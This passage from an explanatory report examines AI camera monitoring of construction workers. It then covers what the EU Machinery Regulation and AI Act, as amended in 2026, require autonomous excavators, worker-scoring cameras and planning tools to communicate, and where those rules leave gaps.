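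Emotions are a weaker basis for judging anyone. GPT-4o's answers matched the human labels in 77% of cases on average, and in one example it called a worker tired when the human label was different. The labels came from someone looking at the photographs, not from the workers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could identify how they felt. A photograph also can't show whether someone sitting down is avoiding work or recovering from heat.

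ConstructAI already links safety data to individual workers by attaching their identities to the video and naming them in its reports. In one phase, it recorded 929 violations by 168 workers, and it has produced more than 9,000 individual feedback reports. Zhang and colleagues say they anonymise footage before storing it in the cloud, but they don't explain how this fits with reports that name people. They also don't say whether employers use the records for pay or discipline, or what the workers think of the system.

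Many hazard reports don't need to name a worker. A manager can replace a missing guardrail without knowing who walked past it. A warning about an unfastened harness has to reach the person wearing it, but the firm could delete the worker's identity from the report once the harness is fastened. Workers would find such limits more convincing than a promise about what the system is for, especially if their representatives could check them. European law also gives workers some rights to information about these systems. Without such protections, a worker might cover a helmet camera during a break and forget to uncover it before climbing.

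## What European law requires machines and AI systems to communicate

Two European Union laws cover much of what site machines and AI systems must communicate. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that machines must meet before anyone may sell or use them in the EU. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems more strictly the more harm they could do. The EU amended both laws in July 2026, and many of the rules that matter on a building site have not yet taken effect.

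### What a machine will do next, and why

The most direct requirement is among the Machinery Regulation's ergonomic principles. It concerns machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at different levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to:

- respond to people appropriately, for example with words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement;
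- communicate planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

A message such as "swinging left to load the truck" would cover both the "what" and the "why".

The duty to communicate planned actions covers only operators. The European Union defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, so a labourer walking past an excavator is not one. The regulation calls anyone in a machine's danger zone an "exposed person", but this duty doesn't mention exposed persons. A manufacturer could therefore argue that showing the excavator's plans on a tablet in the site office is enough.

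Other rules do protect the labourer. An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. If its movements are particularly hazardous, it must carry signs warning people not to approach while it is working. An unsupervised machine must also give a sound or light signal when a fault could endanger someone.

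None of these rules specifically requires an autonomous excavator to signal that its boom is about to swing. The regulation requires a warning before a machine starts if nobody can make sure the danger zone is empty, but for mobile machines this applies only to reversing. Remote-controlled machines that could hit or crush people must signal their movements or protect people in some other way, but that rule doesn't mention autonomous machines. That leaves a general duty to provide any warnings needed for risks that other safeguards don't remove.

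The regulation is more specific about the supervisor, who watches an autonomous machine from a distance. The supervisor must be able to see complete and accurate information about the machine's operation and must be alerted when a situation requires intervention. They can stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not run if this supervisory function is off.

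These requirements apply from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force, and machines already on the market under it can stay there. A firm that fits self-driving equipment to an older excavator may be making a "substantial modification", which would give the firm a manufacturer's duties. Even so, machines that have to communicate their plans are likely to work for many years beside older ones that don't have to.

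### What suppliers and employers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes monitoring and evaluating workers. Four articles deal with communication. The act calls the supplier the "provider" and the firm that uses the system the "deployer".

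| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A system whose output deployers can interpret and use appropriately, with clear instructions on its purpose, accuracy and known risks |
| 14 | Provider | A system that people can monitor, interpret, override and stop, while remaining aware of automation bias |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent and trained overseers with the authority to act, and notice to workers and their representatives before the system comes into use |
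| 86 | Deployer | On request, an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone, and of the decision's main elements |

Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, but doesn't prescribe a measure. An alarm's supplier could therefore still quote whichever of the two false-alarm rates described earlier looks better.

Article 14 aims only to make users aware of automation bias, and Li and colleagues' experiment with an overconfident AI suggested that people who are aware of the bias may still not resist it. A provider could display an on-screen warning about automation bias and still sell a system whose users accept most of its errors.

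Article 26 requires employers to tell workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system, but it doesn't require employers to teach them how to recognise the system's mistakes.

### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of these four articles unchanged. But it moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions, mainly on classification and testing, apply to high-risk systems. Articles 13, 14 and 26 therefore won't apply directly to high-risk AI in an excavator.

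Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, and to its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26 is not among the provisions it must carry over, so the AI Act will require employers to notify workers of a camera system that rates them, but not of AI that steers an excavator near them.

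Older law partly fills this gap. The EU's 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to make workers aware of dangers from equipment in their immediate work area, even if they don't use it themselves. The workers concerned must be able to understand the information.

The main dates, as they stand in December 2026, are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans and its duty to promote AI literacy |
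| 2 August 2026 | Most other parts of the AI Act, including Article 86 |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 for systems listed in Annex III, such as those that evaluate workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

#### Did workers lose protection?

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that the change leaves safeguards unsettled until August 2028. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but they object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, is less concerned. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that the Machinery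 Regulation's own safety requirements still apply in full. It adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products were originally due to apply by August 2027. The Omnibus postponed them by a year for other products as well as machinery, so the decision to move machinery did not by itself cause the delay. The lasting risk is that the Commission will write weaker requirements or miss its deadline.

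Ståhl and Romani also give an example that exposes a gap in the Machinery Regulation. A forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver gets no explanation, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record showing what went wrong.

From January 2027, the European Union requires new machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on the decisions of their safety software and keep it for a year. The record's only purpose is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements, and the rule does not give the driver or the safety representative access to it.

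#### A partial exception in Northern Ireland

Some EU product law also applies in Northern Ireland, although the UK is outside the EU. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* records that the UK government's notification about the Omnibus covers only Article 3, which amends the Machinery Regulation, and not the amendments to the AI Act.

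A contractor in Belfast could therefore be subject to EU rules on what an excavator must communicate but not to the amended EU rules on cameras that score workers. The two sets of rules are still linked, because the new machinery requirements use the AI Act's definition of a high-risk system.

### Three systems on one site

A contractor in an EU country might use an autonomous excavator, a camera system that scores workers' conduct, and a planning tool that only forecasts delays.

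| | Excavator | Camera system | Planning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies to new machines from January 2027 | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Equivalent rules due by August 2028, if the AI is high-risk | Apply from December 2027 | Probably don't apply |
| Article 26 | Doesn't apply if the AI is high-risk | Applies from December 2027 | Probably doesn't apply |
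| Article 86 | Doesn't apply | Applies if a score leads to a decision with serious effects | Probably doesn't apply |
| Main uncertainty | What "self-evolving" means | Whether an older system is exempt | Whether the tool also evaluates people |

#### The excavator

The meaning of "self-evolving" affects what the excavator must communicate and who checks its safety. A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories of products that an outside body must assess, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The Machinery Regulation's definitions don't explain the term. It clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning on site, but it is less clear whether it covers one that its supplier trained in advance and that no longer changes.

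If the term doesn't cover the fixed detector, the manufacturer may in some cases be able to assess the product itself. The detector might also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, and so not have to meet the requirements due in 2028, although the danger to a labourer is the same whether or not the detector learns after sale.

Manufacturers have complained about this uncertainty. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), four industry associations, including one for makers of construction equipment, warned that authorities and firms might interpret some provisions differently. They asked that outside assessment of machine-learning safety systems not start until at least two years after the Commission had clarified the rules. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint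 industry statement on MR requirements*, the associations dropped the request in 2026 without giving a reason.

It can also be unclear which parts of the excavator's software are safety components. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience or better performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that plans the most efficient way to dig probably counts as a safety component if a bad plan could swing the boom into someone, even though it is meant to improve performance.

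#### The camera system

The AI Act lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. It exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, which includes scoring individual workers' conduct. The provider will have to explain the system's limits to the employer, and the employer will have to inform the workers and assign a competent person to oversee the system.

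A camera that only reports missing guardrails is different, because it evaluates the site and not the workers. ConstructAI falls between the two, since it warns of hazards but also names workers in its reports. Much depends on the supplier's stated purpose. An employer who uses a system sold only for hazard detection to rate workers can legally become its provider, with all the provider's duties.

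Workers may not get these protections with older systems. Under the European Union's amended transition rule, the high-risk duties apply to a system first sold before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. New copies of that system are also exempt if the design is unchanged. A contractor could therefore install an old model in 2029 without giving the notice that Article 26 otherwise requires. Data protection law would still apply.

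The right to explanation in Article 86 is narrower than its name suggests. A worker who loses a job because of a low score could ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but a low score alone would not give a worker that right. The article also doesn't clearly require the employer to explain how the model arrived at the score, as a feature attribution would try to do.

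It is unclear whether workers can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the camera system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so AI systems may still use cameras to detect signs of tiredness.

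#### The planning tool

A tool that only forecasts delays is neither a machine nor a way to evaluate workers, so it probably isn't high-risk. The contractor must still take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so firms no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding or guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

A small new feature could change the classification. The tool would probably become high-risk if it started to rank foremen by the delays on their jobs or to assign tasks based on individual workers' past behavior.

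The scaffold checker discussed earlier probably isn't high-risk either, although a wrong "pass" could kill someone. It evaluates designs, not people, and scaffolds aren't among the regulated products whose AI can be classed as high-risk. The AI Act is therefore a poor guide to which tools most need a clear interface. An engineering firm would itself have to demand explanations and error rates from the checker's supplier.

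### Could a designer work from these rules?

An interface specification should state who must understand a message, in what language, and how the designer can show that they understand it. The two laws cover these points only partly.

Under European law, operators must be told a machine's planned actions, deployers must be able to interpret a high-risk AI system's output, and overseers must be able to intervene. A labourer working beside the machine has no explicit right to know its next movement, despite having the most to lose from a misunderstanding.

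The European Union requires information and warnings on a machine to be in a language that users can easily understand, "as determined by the Member State concerned". If Austria chose German, a warning in German would comply even on a site where most of the crew spoke Romanian. Symbols are preferred under the regulation, and they help with simple warnings such as "keep away", but they can't easily explain why a machine has stopped or what it will do next. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that deployers can understand but doesn't specify a language.

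Neither law sets a test of whether operators understand the information they receive. The Machinery Regulation is more specific about noise and lifting. If noise at a workstation exceeds 70 decibels, the manufacturer must state the level, the measurement method and the uncertainty. If there is no fixed workstation, the manufacturer must measure the noise one metre from the machine's surface and 1.6 metres above the floor. For powered lifting machines, the regulation generally sets a static test load 25% above the maximum working load. It gives no comparable method for showing that planned actions are "comprehensible", so a manufacturer could decide that they are without asking any operators.

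#### The case for open wording

The law's open wording allows it to cover very different machines. A bricklaying robot may need to alert one mason to the next block, while an excavator may have to warn a whole crew about its boom. If the law had prescribed a particular light or message in 2023, it might now prevent manufacturers from using a better one. Under the regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective fully, the machine must come as close as possible.

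A fixed test could also encourage manufacturers to design interfaces just to pass it. A poor interface could then pass and look safe, because people might recognise a signal in a quiet room, where they are waiting for it, but miss it on a noisy site.

#### The case for a measurable test

Without a test, manufacturers have little reason to find out whether people understand their machines. In several experiments described in earlier sections, people liked or trusted an interface more but did not get better at catching its errors. A manufacturer could present ratings of liking or trust as evidence that people understand an interface. A measurable test would also reduce the uncertainty that the industry associations complained about.

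The test should measure what people do, above all how many approach an excavator when its signals mean they should stay away.

Such a test needs many participants to rule out rare mistakes. If 60 people all stay away when they should, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 people with no errors. That is a lot for one manufacturer to arrange, but manufacturers could share the cost if they all used the same signals on their machines.

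A sensible compromise would keep the general duty in law and put the test in a harmonised standard. Manufacturers that follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply, and standards are easier to revise than laws. But the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

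The most relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Another draft, prEN 50742, supports the Machinery Regulation but covers protecting a machine's software and data from tampering, not communication with people. As of August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation.

Even before a standard exists, contractors can ask the supplier of an autonomous excavator to test its signals on people who speak the crew's languages and have never worked near the machine, and they can make the purchase depend on the result.
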